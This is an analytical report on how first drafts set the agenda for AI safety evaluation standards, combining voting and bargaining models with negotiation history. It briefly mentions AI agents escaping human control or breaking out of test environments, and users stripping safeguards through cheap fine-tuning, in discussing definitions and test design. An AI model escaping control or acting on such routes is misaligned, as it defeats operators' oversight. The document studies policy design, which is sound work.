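# The agenda-setting power of first drafts in AI safety evaluation standards

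## What an AI safety evaluation standard contains and how one is written

An AI safety evaluation standard is a document that sets out what to test an AI model for, how to run the tests, and how to judge and report the results. Most of these standards cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time, and deal with severe harms such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, or a model escaping human control. AI companies, governments and standards bodies all write them. Each one begins as a first draft, the earliest full text or detailed outline that later negotiation starts from. Scholars of legislatures and of bargaining have argued for decades that whoever writes that text gains power over the outcome, which they call agenda-setting power, because everyone else ends up discussing the writer's proposal instead of their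 own. In AI testing, this power would let whoever writes the first draft largely decide which dangers testers look for and which results count as acceptable.

Even a single test involves many decisions. Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model would help people with no training in biology make a dangerous pathogen. Testers recruit novices and randomly split them into two groups. One group can use the model, the other can only search the web, and both attempt the same steps of a laboratory protocol. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift, or how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* includes a similar example. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, an industry body, in 2023.

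Testers can also use cheaper methods, such as benchmarks, which put a fixed set of questions to the model and mark the answers automatically, and red-teaming, in which experts probe the model for dangerous behaviour. Trials with human subjects directly measure what the model does for a person, which neither of these methods does. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) reports that such trials increasingly inform decisions about AI. It draws on interviews with 16 practitioners and identifies methodological problems throughout the life of a study.

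### The parts of a standard

The description of the biology test above leaves out nearly everything a tester would need to know, including who counts as a novice, how long they get, whether the model's safeguards are switched on, and how big a gap is too big. Whoever writes an evaluation standard answers such questions in advance, and the answers fall into seven parts.

| Part | What the author settles in the biology case | What it fixes |
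|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether the rules cover only models on public release or also models that only staff use | What counts as a risk |
| List of risks | Whether testers look at biology at all, and at human disease only or at crops and livestock too | What counts as a risk |
| Definitions | Who is a novice, and which tasks are dangerous | What counts as a risk |
| Test method | Laboratory work or written questions; safeguards on or off; what the comparison group may use | What counts as a pass |
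| Threshold | How large a gap between the groups calls for more safeguards or a halt | What counts as a pass |
| Reporting | What testers disclose, to whom, and how soon | Who can check the result |
| Who decides | Whether the company, a hired evaluator or a public agency has the last word | Who can overrule the result |

A harm that falls outside the scope, the list or the definitions gets no test, so no model can fail on it. The effect of definitions is easy to overlook. In October 2026, the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which covers AI agents that misbehave during training or testing. The guidance defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence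 rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported that US agencies have mostly written "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" since a September 2026 executive order, with no change to the legal definition. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. Under this wording, an agent that breaks out of its test environment because an attacker hijacked it has not caused a control incident, whatever damage it does. There may be good reasons to handle hijacking elsewhere, but whoever wrote the definition made that choice for every later reader.

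The threshold for passing has meaning only in combination with the test method. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that novices in a laboratory trial finished the core tasks no more often with mid-2025 models than with the internet alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices answering biology questions at a computer were about four times as accurate with a model. The results do not contradict each other, because the tasks differed. But an author who set the threshold at "no significant uplift" and then chose between these two methods would in effect also be deciding whether the model passed.

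A similar choice is whether to test a model with or without its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum separates tests of what a model can do at its most capable, before developers add safeguards, from tests of what it does with them in place. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) conclude that Meta's test of whether Llama 3 would comply with requests for harmful content was a poor guide to real-world risk. The test did not account for users removing the safeguards, which they could do cheaply by training the model a little further. NIST has made the more general complaint that claims about an AI system's abilities often do not match what the test measured. For example, an evaluator reports "mathematical reasoning" when the test recorded the share of maths problems the system got right.

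A careful method section is therefore long. In their taskforce proposal, Paskov and colleagues say it should cover sample sizes and statistical power, evidence that the test questions did not leak into the model's training data, the effort testers must put into drawing out the model's full ability, and enough documentation for another laboratory to repeat the work. They also want software that lets outsiders run the same test on different machines. If an author leaves out one of these points, whoever runs the test decides it, and at present that is usually the developer.

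*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons why reporting and the question of who decides matter. Outside assessors who want non-public information usually get it through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Readers often cannot tell whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define the measures and criteria themselves instead of checking a company against an approach the company chose. Auditors would then decide part of the method and threshold that the standard would otherwise set.

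### Four kinds of document

Documents with these parts come in four kinds, which differ in how far anyone has to obey them.

A company framework, or frontier safety framework, is a company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. The company can rewrite it. In spring 2024, sixteen companies voluntarily promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, as Paskov and colleagues recount. California's SB 53 added some legal force in 2025 by requiring large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but it left most of the content to the developer.

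Government guidance carries an agency's authority, but no one is required to follow it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, announced in January 2026, introduced draft guidance for technical staff who run benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduced another draft in November. Guidance can still gain force if purchasers write it into contracts or courts come to treat it as what a careful company would do.

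A code of practice tied to a law is closer to compulsory. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Following the Act's code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, is one way to meet that duty. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to satisfy the Commission by some other adequate means, while a signatory can rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act. Paskov and colleagues list the enforcement powers that back the code: the Commission's AI Office can demand information, request safety measures, take a model off the market and impose fines. The Act made these powers enforceable against model developers from 2 August 2026.

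A formal consensus standard comes from a body such as ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, whose committees take a text through several stages of comment and voting. The standards themselves are voluntary, but companies follow ISO 13485 for medical devices, or ISO/IEC 15408 for the security of computer products, because customers and regulators expect it. In the EU, a formal standard can carry more legal weight than a code of practice, because once the Commission has accepted a European standard as meeting the Act's requirements, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply.

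How binding a document is when first drafted is a poor predictor of its later influence, because drafters borrow from earlier documents. NIST, NSA and CISA explicitly based their ten voluntary practices on NIST's existing cybersecurity framework. In the same way, a definition in a company policy can be copied into guidance and then into a code, and gain legal effect long after anyone last debated it.

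A small group usually writes the first draft. For NIST's benchmark guidance, staff at its centre for frontier AI wrote a text that drew on their work with leading US AI organisations and on measurement research. (The centre was then called CAISI and is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) They published the draft on 30 January 2026 and gave the public 60 days to respond by email. NIST invited comments on any aspect of the draft, so commenters could challenge its scope, but it asked in particular about important practices that were missing and "within the document's scope".

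### Why a first draft might survive

If the final version of a standard closely resembles its first draft, the draft could have caused the resemblance in three ways.

Procedural rules may have protected the first draft. Under what political scientists call a closed rule, members can only accept or reject a proposal, so they may accept a text they dislike if rejecting it would leave them with no standard. Under an open rule, they can amend the proposal, but amending takes time and votes, and a chair may control both.

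The draft may also have influenced people through anchoring, the tendency for judgements to drift towards a number seen first. A committee member who would otherwise have proposed a low threshold may propose a higher one, without noticing the shift, after reading a draft that contains a high figure.

Or the drafted test may have survived because it was too much work to replace. A critic can object in a minute that a test is too easy, but writing a better one for the biology case takes people who have run such trials, money to recruit novices, and access to the model before its release. Brundage and colleagues describe how little outsiders see of developers' internal practice, which suggests that knowledge may be scarcer here than votes or time. If so, a committee could have an open procedure and still keep most of what its best-informed member proposed.

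A rival explanation is that a competent author finds out beforehand what the other parties want and writes a draft they will accept. The text then survives because the author predicted the outcome rather than influenced it, and someone else's draft would have led to the same standard after a few more meetings.

A drafter may both predict what a committee will accept and influence what it chooses, which makes forecasting and power hard to separate. Suppose a committee would accept any threshold for the biology test between a 10-point and a 30-point gap in success rates. A company that prefers lenient rules proposes 30 in its draft, and the committee adopts it. The company correctly forecast that 30 would pass, but it also obtained the most lenient rule the committee would tolerate. If a public safety institute had written the draft, it might have obtained 10. The power of the first draft is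 the difference between those two outcomes. If the committee would have settled on 20 whoever wrote the draft, the adoption of a draft proposing 20 shows only that the drafter was well informed.

Measuring how much of a draft survives therefore does little to distinguish the four explanations, since much of it should survive under any of them. It is more informative to vary one factor at a time. If procedural rules protect the draft, similar drafts should change more where amendments are easy, and there should be cases in which most members wanted a change but could not make it. If anchoring protects it, a randomly chosen opening figure should influence the final one even when it is easy to change, especially among people with no firm view. Experiments can test this directly. If critics lack labour and knowledge, giving them staff, money and access to models should lead them to overturn more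 of the text, and intricate test methods should last longer than easily rewritten lists and numbers. If drafters forecast what others will accept, changing the drafter should make little difference to the final text, and drafts should depart from their drafters' known preferences towards what others had already said they would accept.

A draft's influence is as hard to judge when its text changes as when it survives. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that President Trump, in a June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity, asked developers for a month of government access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The cut could mean that the draft had little influence. No rule protected the 90-day figure, since a president can sign whatever text he likes. But the figure may also have made the final period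 longer than it would otherwise have been, if the White House would have asked for two weeks, for example, or for no access at all. Telling which happened would require knowing what the White House would have written without ever seeing the 90-day figure.

Researchers rarely have that kind of knowledge, and the available records only partly make up for it. The most useful record would contain every dated draft, every comment, and the name of whoever proposed each change. NIST told commenters on its benchmark guidance that it did not plan to publish their feedback, although their emails might be subject to public disclosure. Without those emails, an outsider can compare successive versions but cannot see which objections the authors rejected. Drafts that badly misjudged their audience may also never be published, so the public record probably makes authors look better at predicting their audience's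 response than they are. The comment period on NIST's uplift draft runs until 22 February 2027, and a researcher could still ask likely commenters who have not read the draft what test they would have designed themselves.

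## Agenda-control models and the power to propose

In a formal model, unlike in a real negotiation, a researcher can hold fixed what each member wants and how the group votes, change only the proposer, and see how far the outcome moves. Economists and political scientists have built such models since the 1970s, mostly to study legislatures and local budgets. Members in these models know exactly what they want, so an opening figure cannot sway them, and any power the proposer has comes from the rules.

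### One proposal, taken or left

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models how many American school districts set their budgets. A board proposes an amount, and residents can only vote yes or no. If they vote no, spending reverts to an amount that the law already fixes. This amount is the reversion point, the outcome that holds when a proposal fails. The board is the agenda setter because it alone decides what residents vote on.

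Earlier theory held that majority voting should produce the budget preferred by the median voter, who has as many neighbours wanting more spending as wanting less. This prediction holds when rival proposals compete. A board without rivals can ask for more than the median voter wants, since nobody else may offer a better budget. Each resident compares the proposal with the fallback and votes yes unless the proposal is worse. Residents will therefore accept a less appealing proposal when the fallback is poorer.

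If members dislike overshooting and undershooting their preferred level equally, the median member is indifferent between a reversion point *q* below their preferred level *m* and a proposal equally far above it, at 2*m* − *q*. A setter who wants more than *m* can therefore get anything up to 2*m* − *q* under a closed rule, which allows no amendments.

Suppose a committee has to decide how strict a test for dangerous biology should be, on a scale from 0 (no test) to 10. Its three members prefer 2, 4 and 7, and an outside drafter with no vote writes the proposal. No standard exists, so *q* is 0. The member at 2 will accept anything up to 4, the member at 4 anything up to 8, and the member at 7 anything on the scale. A proposal needs two votes, so a strict drafter whose ideal is 9 can get 8, with the support of the members at 4 and 7. A lax drafter whose ideal is 2 gets 2, because all three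 members prefer a weak test to none.

Under an open rule, the drafter's identity doesn't affect the outcome, because someone can always propose 4 instead and a majority prefers 4 to any other level. If every member must consent and nobody can amend, the strict drafter has to satisfy the member at 2 and gets only 4.

Now suppose a mild standard at 3 is already in force. The member at 4 will go no higher than 5, so a strict drafter can get at most 5 by majority. The lax drafter would like to move from 3 to 2, but the members at 4 and 7 vote that down. If everyone must consent, the standard stays at 3, because the member at 2 blocks any increase and the other two block any cut.

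| Standard in force | How the committee decides | Result with strict drafter (9) | Result with lax drafter (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | Majority, no amendments | 8 | 2 |
| None (0) | Everyone must consent, no amendments | 4 | 2 |
| None (0) | Majority, free amendment | 4 | 4 |
| Mild (3) | Majority, no amendments | 5 | 3 |
| Mild (3) | Everyone must consent, no amendments | 3 | 3 |
| Mild (3) | Majority, free amendment | 4 | 4 |

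The gap between the last two columns measures the power of the first draft. Under a closed majority rule, the gap is six points when no standard exists and two points when a mild one is already in place, so a drafter has the most to gain in a new field. With no standard in force, requiring consent reduces what the strict drafter obtains from 8 to 4 but does not change what the lax drafter obtains.

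Oregon let each school district raise a sum without a vote, based on its 1916 spending and increased by 6% a year. In many districts the sum was zero. Romer and Rosenthal argued that those districts should end up with larger budgets than districts that had spent freely in 1916, because voters fear school closures more than cuts. They also doubted "zero-base" budgeting, which would make every programme justify its whole budget afresh, because an agency that controls its own proposal might welcome a fallback of zero. Similarly, in standards writing, someone who fears a strict drafter should want a mild standard adopted early, since in the example that lowers the strictest attainable result from 8 to 5.

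The formula depends on the symmetry assumption. In one of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, three voters decide how much to spend replacing an old bridge, and the voter whose approval limits the setter changes several times as the old bridge's condition improves. In such a case, a drafter who satisfied only the median member could misjudge the vote.

### Several issues at once

A real standard settles its list of risks, test methods, thresholds and reporting duties together. With more than one issue, usually no text beats every other in a majority vote, so a chair who controls the order of voting has far more room to steer the result than with a single issue.

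Suppose a committee must divide 100 hours of required testing among biology, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, and each of three members cares about only one of these. The starting split is nearly even, at 34, 33 and 33 hours respectively. The chair wants as much time as possible spent on cyberattacks, and first proposes 0, 45 and 55. The cyber member and the loss-of-control member both gain, so the proposal passes. The chair then proposes 1, 99 and 0. This also passes, because the biology member gains an hour and the cyber member gains 54, but it leaves the loss-of-control member, who voted for the first change, with nothing.

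McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed how general this problem is. A chain of majority votes can lead from nearly any starting point to nearly any other, including outcomes that every member likes less than some available alternative. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to members with almost any continuous preferences, as long as no two members' preferences coincide even locally.

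The theorem proves that such a chain exists, but not that a chair could get a committee to follow it. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller found that moving voting towards the centre of members' preferences is much easier than moving it away, so plausible agendas will probably end near the middle. A chair may also have to know everyone's preferences and hope that members cast each vote without thinking ahead to the next.

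*Agenda Influence and its Implications* describes a test of agenda control on a flying club that had to choose a new fleet of aircraft. Michael Levine, who wrote the paper with Plott, belonged to the club and helped plan the meeting. The two surveyed the members' preferences, then arranged the meeting as a series of questions, each of which narrowed the list of possible fleets. They chose the order to favour the fleet they wanted, and the club voted for it.

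One meeting cannot show what the club would have bought under another agenda, so Plott and Levine (1978) tested the agenda's influence in the laboratory in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*. They set participants' preferences by paying each person according to the option the group chose, then varied only the agenda. Groups with the same preferences chose different options under different agendas, largely as the researchers had predicted. Participants did not know one another's payoffs, so they had little chance to look ahead and vote strategically. Members of a standards committee who have argued about the same clauses for a year know much more about one another's preferences, which gives them more chance to do so.

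### Closed and open rules

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, one body holds the right to propose. Baron and Ferejohn (1989), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, gave that right to a member picked at random, who proposes how to divide a fixed sum. Under the closed rule, the members vote on the proposal immediately. If a majority rejects it, the next proposer is again picked at random, and the delay multiplies the value of the sum by a factor δ, slightly below 1.

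The proposer's share depends on what the other members can expect if they refuse. With *n* members, each expects on average 1/*n* of the sum in the next round, which is worth δ/*n* now. The proposer needs (*n* − 1)/2 votes besides their own, offers δ/*n* for each, and keeps 1 − δ(*n* − 1)/2*n*. In a committee of three patient members, the proposer keeps about two-thirds, one colleague gets about a third, and the other gets nothing. Even in a very large legislature, the proposer keeps about half.

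Under their open rule, another member, also picked at random, can either endorse the proposal, which sends it to a vote, or offer an amendment. If there is an amendment, the members vote on whether it or the original proposal goes forward to the next round. To avoid an amendment, the proposer has to appeal to the next member picked without knowing who that will be. Satisfying everyone would leave the proposer with a smaller share, so the proposer usually satisfies some members and takes a chance on the rest. As a result, agreement can take several rounds.

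Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, found a gap in Baron and Ferejohn's analysis, which assumed that a member who would rather amend a proposal would also vote against it. A member who would have amended the text may still vote yes once another member has endorsed it, because a no vote makes everyone wait another round. The proposer can then make generous offers to a few potential endorsers and leave the others with little. Britz and Gersbach therefore find longer delays and less equal shares than Baron and Ferejohn predicted. The proposer still has an advantage but has to share it with the endorser. In some cases the delays are so harmful that every member, before knowing who will propose, would be better off if amendments were not allowed.

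These problems are milder in small groups. Britz and Gersbach suggest letting a small, representative committee bargain under an open rule and then putting its text to the full legislature for a yes-or-no vote. Many standards bodies already work roughly this way, with a working group arguing over the text and a wider membership voting on it. The suggestion depends on the small group being representative, which is hard to arrange in frontier AI testing.

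Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer (2003) compared the open and closed rules in a laboratory experiment, in a paper also titled *Bargaining in Legislatures*. As expected, groups took longer and divided the money more equally under the open rule. Groups were also much more likely under the closed rule to give money only to the bare majority they needed, a difference that Baron and Ferejohn's model did not predict for this experiment. Allowing amendments reduced the proposer's advantage, but the proposer still got more than the other members of the winning coalition, even though participants could write an amendment in seconds.

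### A drafter who rewrites between votes

McKelvey's chair relied on members who did not look ahead. In 1984 Shepsle and Weingast showed that members who do look ahead can hold a chair to a narrower set of outcomes, if the chair must fix the whole sequence of proposals in advance. Drafters seldom have to do that, and they adjust each new text to how the last round went.

Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, worked out what happens when a single setter can adapt in this way and every member foresees it. The testing-hours example shows most of the logic. Suppose all three members know that there will be exactly two votes. If they reject the first proposal, the split stays at 34, 33 and 33, and in the last vote the chair will offer the loss-of-control member 34 hours, the smallest offer that wins a majority. The result is then 0, 66 and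 34. If they accept the first proposal, the result is 1, 99 and 0. The biology member therefore votes yes to get one hour rather than none, and the cyber member votes yes to get 99 rather than 66. The loss-of-control member foresees the outcome this time but is outvoted.

Ali and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the setter gets their favourite outcome whatever rule was in force at the start. The result requires a property they call manipulability, which means that for every outcome except the setter's favourite, there is an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer. This property almost always holds in standard models with three or more issues, and when the setter can attach side payments to a proposal. With side payments and simple majority voting, three rounds are enough. In one of their examples, all three voters rank the final policy below the one they started with.

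Diermeier and Fong (2011), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that a setter who can keep returning to the same issue is weaker than one who gets a single chance. A 2010 version of the paper gives an example with ten indivisible dollars. The setter starts with 3, one voter with 3 and another with 4. If there is only one vote, the setter proposes to take 7, leave the first voter with 3 and give the second nothing. The first voter is no worse off and agrees.

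If the setter can reopen the deal, a voter who accepts 3 dollars while the other voter gets nothing could later lose the money. The setter could next propose taking all 10 dollars, and the voter with nothing would have no reason to object. A voter with 3 dollars therefore protects that share by refusing any deal that leaves the other with less than 3. The setter ends up with 4 dollars and each voter with 3. The setter would do better by promising never to reopen the deal.

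Most of the disagreement comes from whether voters know which round is last. The biology member gave in because only one vote remained, so there was no future bargaining position to protect. In Diermeier and Fong's model, voters never know that a vote is the last one. Ali and colleagues accept that an open-ended process severely limits the setter, and conclude that a setter without a natural deadline should create one. Diermeier and Fong's result also depends on dividing the money in whole units, which they consider a harmless assumption for real budgets.

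People may not reason as far ahead as either model requires. Ali, Bernheim and Fan showed in 2019 that if members can partly predict who will hold bargaining power next, the first proposer should be able to take everything under a closed rule. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) reports an experiment close to that case. Groups of three divided 240 points, could chat before each proposal, and knew both the current proposer and who would propose next if they rejected the offer. Its main finding is that strategic complexity made the divisions more equal. This should lower expectations of the extreme outcomes the theory predicts. However, students splitting points have fairness to guide them, and it is much less obvious what a fair threshold for a biology test would be.

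### How far the models fit standards committees

Rosenthal (2012) later wrote in *The Setter Model* that the original model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. He argued that predicting an outcome requires specifying what the setter and the voters want, the rules, whether voters look ahead, and what everyone knows. Standards committees differ from the model on nearly all of these points, though not every difference weakens the drafter.

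Most committees allow amendments, which in the simple model would bring the outcome to 4 whoever wrote the draft. But someone has to turn the comments into the next version. In Baron and Ferejohn's open rule, the member who can amend is chosen at random. If the same editor writes every version, the process is closer to the one Ali and colleagues study, and they show that their result extends to open-rule bargaining when one setter makes all the proposals. An outsider assessing a committee should therefore find out who writes the drafts after the first round, as well as whether amendments are allowed.

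The models also assume that anyone can write an amendment without spending any resources. In the earlier example of a committee with no standard in force, the result depends on who has the staff to draft a workable alternative. If only the member at 2 does, a draft at 8 will meet a counterproposal close to 2, which the member at 4 also prefers to 8. A strict drafter who expects this will start at 4, the only level that no amendment can beat. If only the member at 7 does, the draft comes down from 8 only as far as 7. A single well-resourced rival can therefore constrain the drafter as much as a fully open process would, provided the rival wants something different from the drafter. Two AI companies with similar interests would not constrain each other much, even if both had excellent laboratories.

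*Propose or Vote* (2025) directly models competition to write the proposal. Each member chooses between proposing and keeping their vote, and two proposals then face each other. This competition does not guarantee a moderate result, because with an even number of members some equilibria lead to more extreme proposals. Rival drafts of a technical standard also take a lot of work to produce, and a committee that adopts one text as its working draft early on ends the competition before most members know what they would have proposed.

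Consensus limits a drafter more firmly than amendment rules do. In standards bodies, it usually means that no important participant maintains a serious objection, so not every member has a veto. The closer a committee comes to giving each member a veto, the less Ali and colleagues' result applies, because a drafter cannot use bundled issues or side payments to get a text past someone who can block it. The drawback is that consensus protects whatever rules are already in force. Where there are very few, members who want weak rules can block a strict draft, while a drafter who wants weak rules is hardly constrained.

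Voluntary adoption has a similar effect. Majority support for 8 is useful to the drafter only if the member at 2 must obey the result. A company at 2 that can ignore the published standard will compare following it with carrying on as before, so a drafter who wants that company to comply may have to propose no more than 4, even if a majority would support 8.

Committees also tend to vote late, after months of comments and revisions, when members often face a finished text that they can only accept or reject, as voters do with a school budget. Britz and Gersbach note that members feel time pressure when they vote on an endorsed proposal, because rejecting it means another round, whereas choosing between a proposal and an amendment leads to another round either way. A deadline adds to this pressure. It also gives an editor who redrafts after each round a known last vote, which the agenda setter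 in Ali and colleagues' model needs. However, standards come up for revision, and members who expect the next revision to reopen the text have the reason Diermeier and Fong describe to refuse a deal that leaves an ally exposed.

The reversion point is harder to identify than in Oregon, where anyone could calculate it. If talks on an evaluation standard fail, companies keep their own frameworks, and existing laws still apply. Romer and Rosenthal's model lets each voter face a different fallback, and the parties here clearly would. A developer that already runs demanding biology tests loses little if there is no standard, while an agency without access to models may lose its only means of checking them. If a company selling in the EU would find it burdensome to satisfy the Commission without the code of practice, the code's drafters have leverage over that company that drafters of purely voluntary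 guidance lack.

Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the setter knows every voter's preferences. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024) drops that assumption and lets the setter revise proposals that voters have rejected. The setter then learns from each rejection something about what voters will accept, and a voter may reject a tolerable text in the hope of a better one. This describes many comment rounds fairly well, but the paper still assumes that members know their own preferences. In AI testing, a member may have no settled view on whether a 20-point gap between novices with and without a model is strict or lenient. Until they form one, nobody can place them on the scale that the formula starts from.

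## Negotiating from a single text

Diplomats often begin talks without knowing what the other side would accept, and the other side may not know either. One way to find out is to show everyone a draft that nobody has formally proposed and ask what is wrong with it. Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, and Howard Raiffa, a Harvard decision theorist, popularised this method in the early 1980s as the one-text procedure. All parties criticise the draft, called a single negotiating text, instead of writing rival drafts.

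### How the procedure works

*Overview of the One-Text Procedure*, a training sheet (Vantage Partners, 2002), describes the steps. A drafter interviews each party about what it needs and why, then writes a rough text, sometimes leaving disputed figures blank. The drafter asks everyone what would be wrong with such an agreement. The parties cannot yet accept or reject any part of the text, and they cannot edit it, because edits from several parties would conflict. The drafter listens without defending the text or making promises, then rewrites it. This cycle repeats until time runs out or the drafter can find no further improvement. The parties then accept or reject the whole text.

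That last step is a closed rule, so after weeks of criticising drafts the parties can only accept or reject the final text, as Oregon's voters could with a school budget. The ban on editing also gives the drafter more control than an ordinary committee editor has, because a party can complain that a threshold is too high but cannot write in a lower one.

The parties have some influence over the text because they may reject the final version if the drafter ignores serious criticism. But they might accept any of several different texts. Suppose a company and a public safety institute each score possible testing standards from 0 to 100. The first draft scores 60 with the company and 20 with the institute. An impartial mediator makes only changes that leave neither side worse off, and stops at 75 and 45, when any further gain for one side would lower the other's score. If the first draft had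 scored 20 and 60, the same mediator could have stopped at 45 and 75. Both sides gain from the revisions in each case, but the starting point determines which side does better. A mediator can reduce this effect by trying very different approaches in the early drafts, as Vantage Partners suggests.

Vantage Partners also advise choosing a drafter who cares more about reaching agreement than about its exact terms, and preferably one with no direct stake. In their own example, however, an invented dispute over a gas pipeline, the drafter does have a direct stake, as a vice president of one of the companies involved. He doesn't ask the other parties' permission, because trust is low, and he briefs an ally beforehand who then shows the others how to criticise the draft. Almost everyone eventually agrees. Because the example is invented, it isn't evidence that the procedure works, but it does illustrate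 how an interested party could take over the drafting while appearing to be only a helpful organiser.

The best-known real case is the Camp David summit of September 1978, where US President Jimmy Carter mediated between Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel. After the two leaders stopped speaking, Carter carried proposals between them, according to DocsTeach, a US National Archives teaching site. Both sides accepted the twenty-third draft, according to *Symposium Book Club*, a discussion of Lawrence Wright's history of the summit, and Fisher and William Ury gave roughly the same number in *Getting to Yes* in 1981. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the summit's records confirms that successive annotated drafts survive but gives no count. There were also two framework documents, so 23 is best treated as the conventional figure.

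Besides using the drafts, Carter set a deadline and threatened both sides with the loss of their relationship with the United States. The threat made failing to agree worse for both leaders, which widened the range of texts they would accept.

Some mediators wait before showing anyone a text. Harold Saunders, one of the American experts at Camp David, recalled in *International Negotiation* that Henry Kissinger spent more than a week of his 1974 shuttle between Israel and Syria discussing only principles. Kissinger thought that if drafting began too early, arguments over words would obscure the real disagreements. But the Americans always arrived with their own draft of the final agreement, which they did not show to the parties. A draft can therefore guide a mediator's questions well before the other parties see it, and a study that starts from the first published text would miss this influence.

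### Three chairs draft the law of the sea

The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea (1973–1982) is a much fuller test of a single text. It had to settle how far out to sea a country's rights extend, who may fish there, how ships may pass through straits, and who may mine the deep seabed. The 1974 session in Caracas produced no agreement, although it lasted ten weeks and drew some 5,000 delegates and observers from 148 states, as McWhinney recounts in *The Codifying Conference as an Instrument of International Law*.

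When delegates met again in Geneva in spring 1975, the committee with the widest remit was working from a list of alternative wordings. The United Nations' *Provisional Summary Record of the Fifty-Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1975) records Mexico's delegate complaining that three weeks of discussion had not settled any of the 243 provisions on the list. He argued that negotiating without a basic text would doom the conference to failure.

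The conference president, Hamilton Shirley Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka, proposed that the chair of each of the three main committees write a single text. Delegates understood that this would give the chairs power. Some objected that no single text could take account of every state's interests. The Ivory Coast, speaking for the African states, wanted each interest group's work to go before the full committee before its chair began writing. Greece liked the idea but thought the chairs needed two or three months, after which delegates could submit amendments but no new alternatives. Later that day, 18 April, the conference asked for the texts, and the chairs had less than three weeks to write them.

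The United Nations' *Informal Single Negotiating Text* (1975), dated 7 May, contained about 300 articles. In a note at the front, Amerasinghe called it a "procedural device" that gave delegates only a basis for negotiation. It was not an accepted compromise, and every delegation kept the right to propose amendments or new provisions. Stevenson and Oxman (1975), in *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea*, note that delegates received the text on the last day of the session, so they went home without debating it.

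Krueger, Knight and colleagues (1976), a group of advisers to the US government, doubted that the text would stay as open as the note promised. In *The Third United Nations Law of the Sea Conference*, they wrote that first drafts often "take on a life of their own". They argued that people come close to presuming a draft is agreed unless someone objects strongly. Delegates then spend their effort on fine points of wording, and large changes become harder the longer the text remains the basis for talks. The advisers predicted that developed countries would fight the part on seabed mining, while the other two parts would see few major changes. The prediction proved largely correct, though it partly reflected American preferences, since the advisers disliked the seabed part and found much of the rest acceptable.

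The conference also allows a rare comparison of what two drafters wrote for the same committee. Reynaldo Galindo Pohl of El Salvador wrote the part on coastal waters and the high seas. Miles (1977), in *The structure and effects of the decision process in the Seabed Committee*, reports that Andrés Aguilar of Venezuela, who chaired the committee in Caracas, had already prepared a single text there. Other delegates persuaded Aguilar that it was the wrong time to introduce it. Galindo Pohl's version was reportedly "not strikingly different", which suggests that both men were writing down a compromise that was already forming, with territorial waters of up to 12 miles and an economic zone of 200 miles. However, both came from coastal Latin American countries, and Venezuela had co-sponsored an early proposal for such a zone, so a chair from a landlocked country such as Austria or Nepal might have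 written something else.

On seabed mining, the drafter mattered more. Christopher Pinto of Sri Lanka, who led the working group, consulted rich and poor countries and produced a compromise that reserved nine seats on the council of a new seabed authority for the most industrialised countries with large investments or advanced technology in seabed mining. Important decisions would need a three-quarters majority. Paul Engo of Cameroon, the committee chair, instead presented a text that reserved only six of 36 seats, for a looser category that included large mineral importers, and required a majority of two-thirds plus one. Both changes made it easier for developing countries to outvote the countries that would do the mining.

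Krueger and colleagues say that Engo extensively rewrote Pinto's draft. Stevenson and Oxman, who had both represented the United States at the conference, say that Pinto's revised version missed the deadline. The accounts aren't independent, since Stevenson was also a member of Krueger's group, and neither includes the view of anyone from Engo's side. In both accounts, though, the conference started from a text quite different from the one that Pinto, who led the working group, thought might win agreement. Replacing the drafter seems to have mattered mainly where delegations had not already converged.

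### What survived until 1982

The chairs revised their texts in May 1976, and in July 1977 the conference combined them in one composite text. The United Nations' *Memorandum by the President of the Conference on document A/CONF.62/WP.10* (1977) sets out the rules for the merger. Amerasinghe could make suggestions, but each chair had the final say on his own committee's matters. The previous wording stayed where no negotiations had taken place, apart from consequential changes. Amerasinghe declined to share responsibility for the chairs' decisions, but denied that this was "a new doctrine of collective irresponsibility".

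The memorandum also compared the composite text with the draft that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, had prepared for an earlier conference in 1958. The 1958 draft stood unless the required majority rejected it, but the composite text was to have no such protection.

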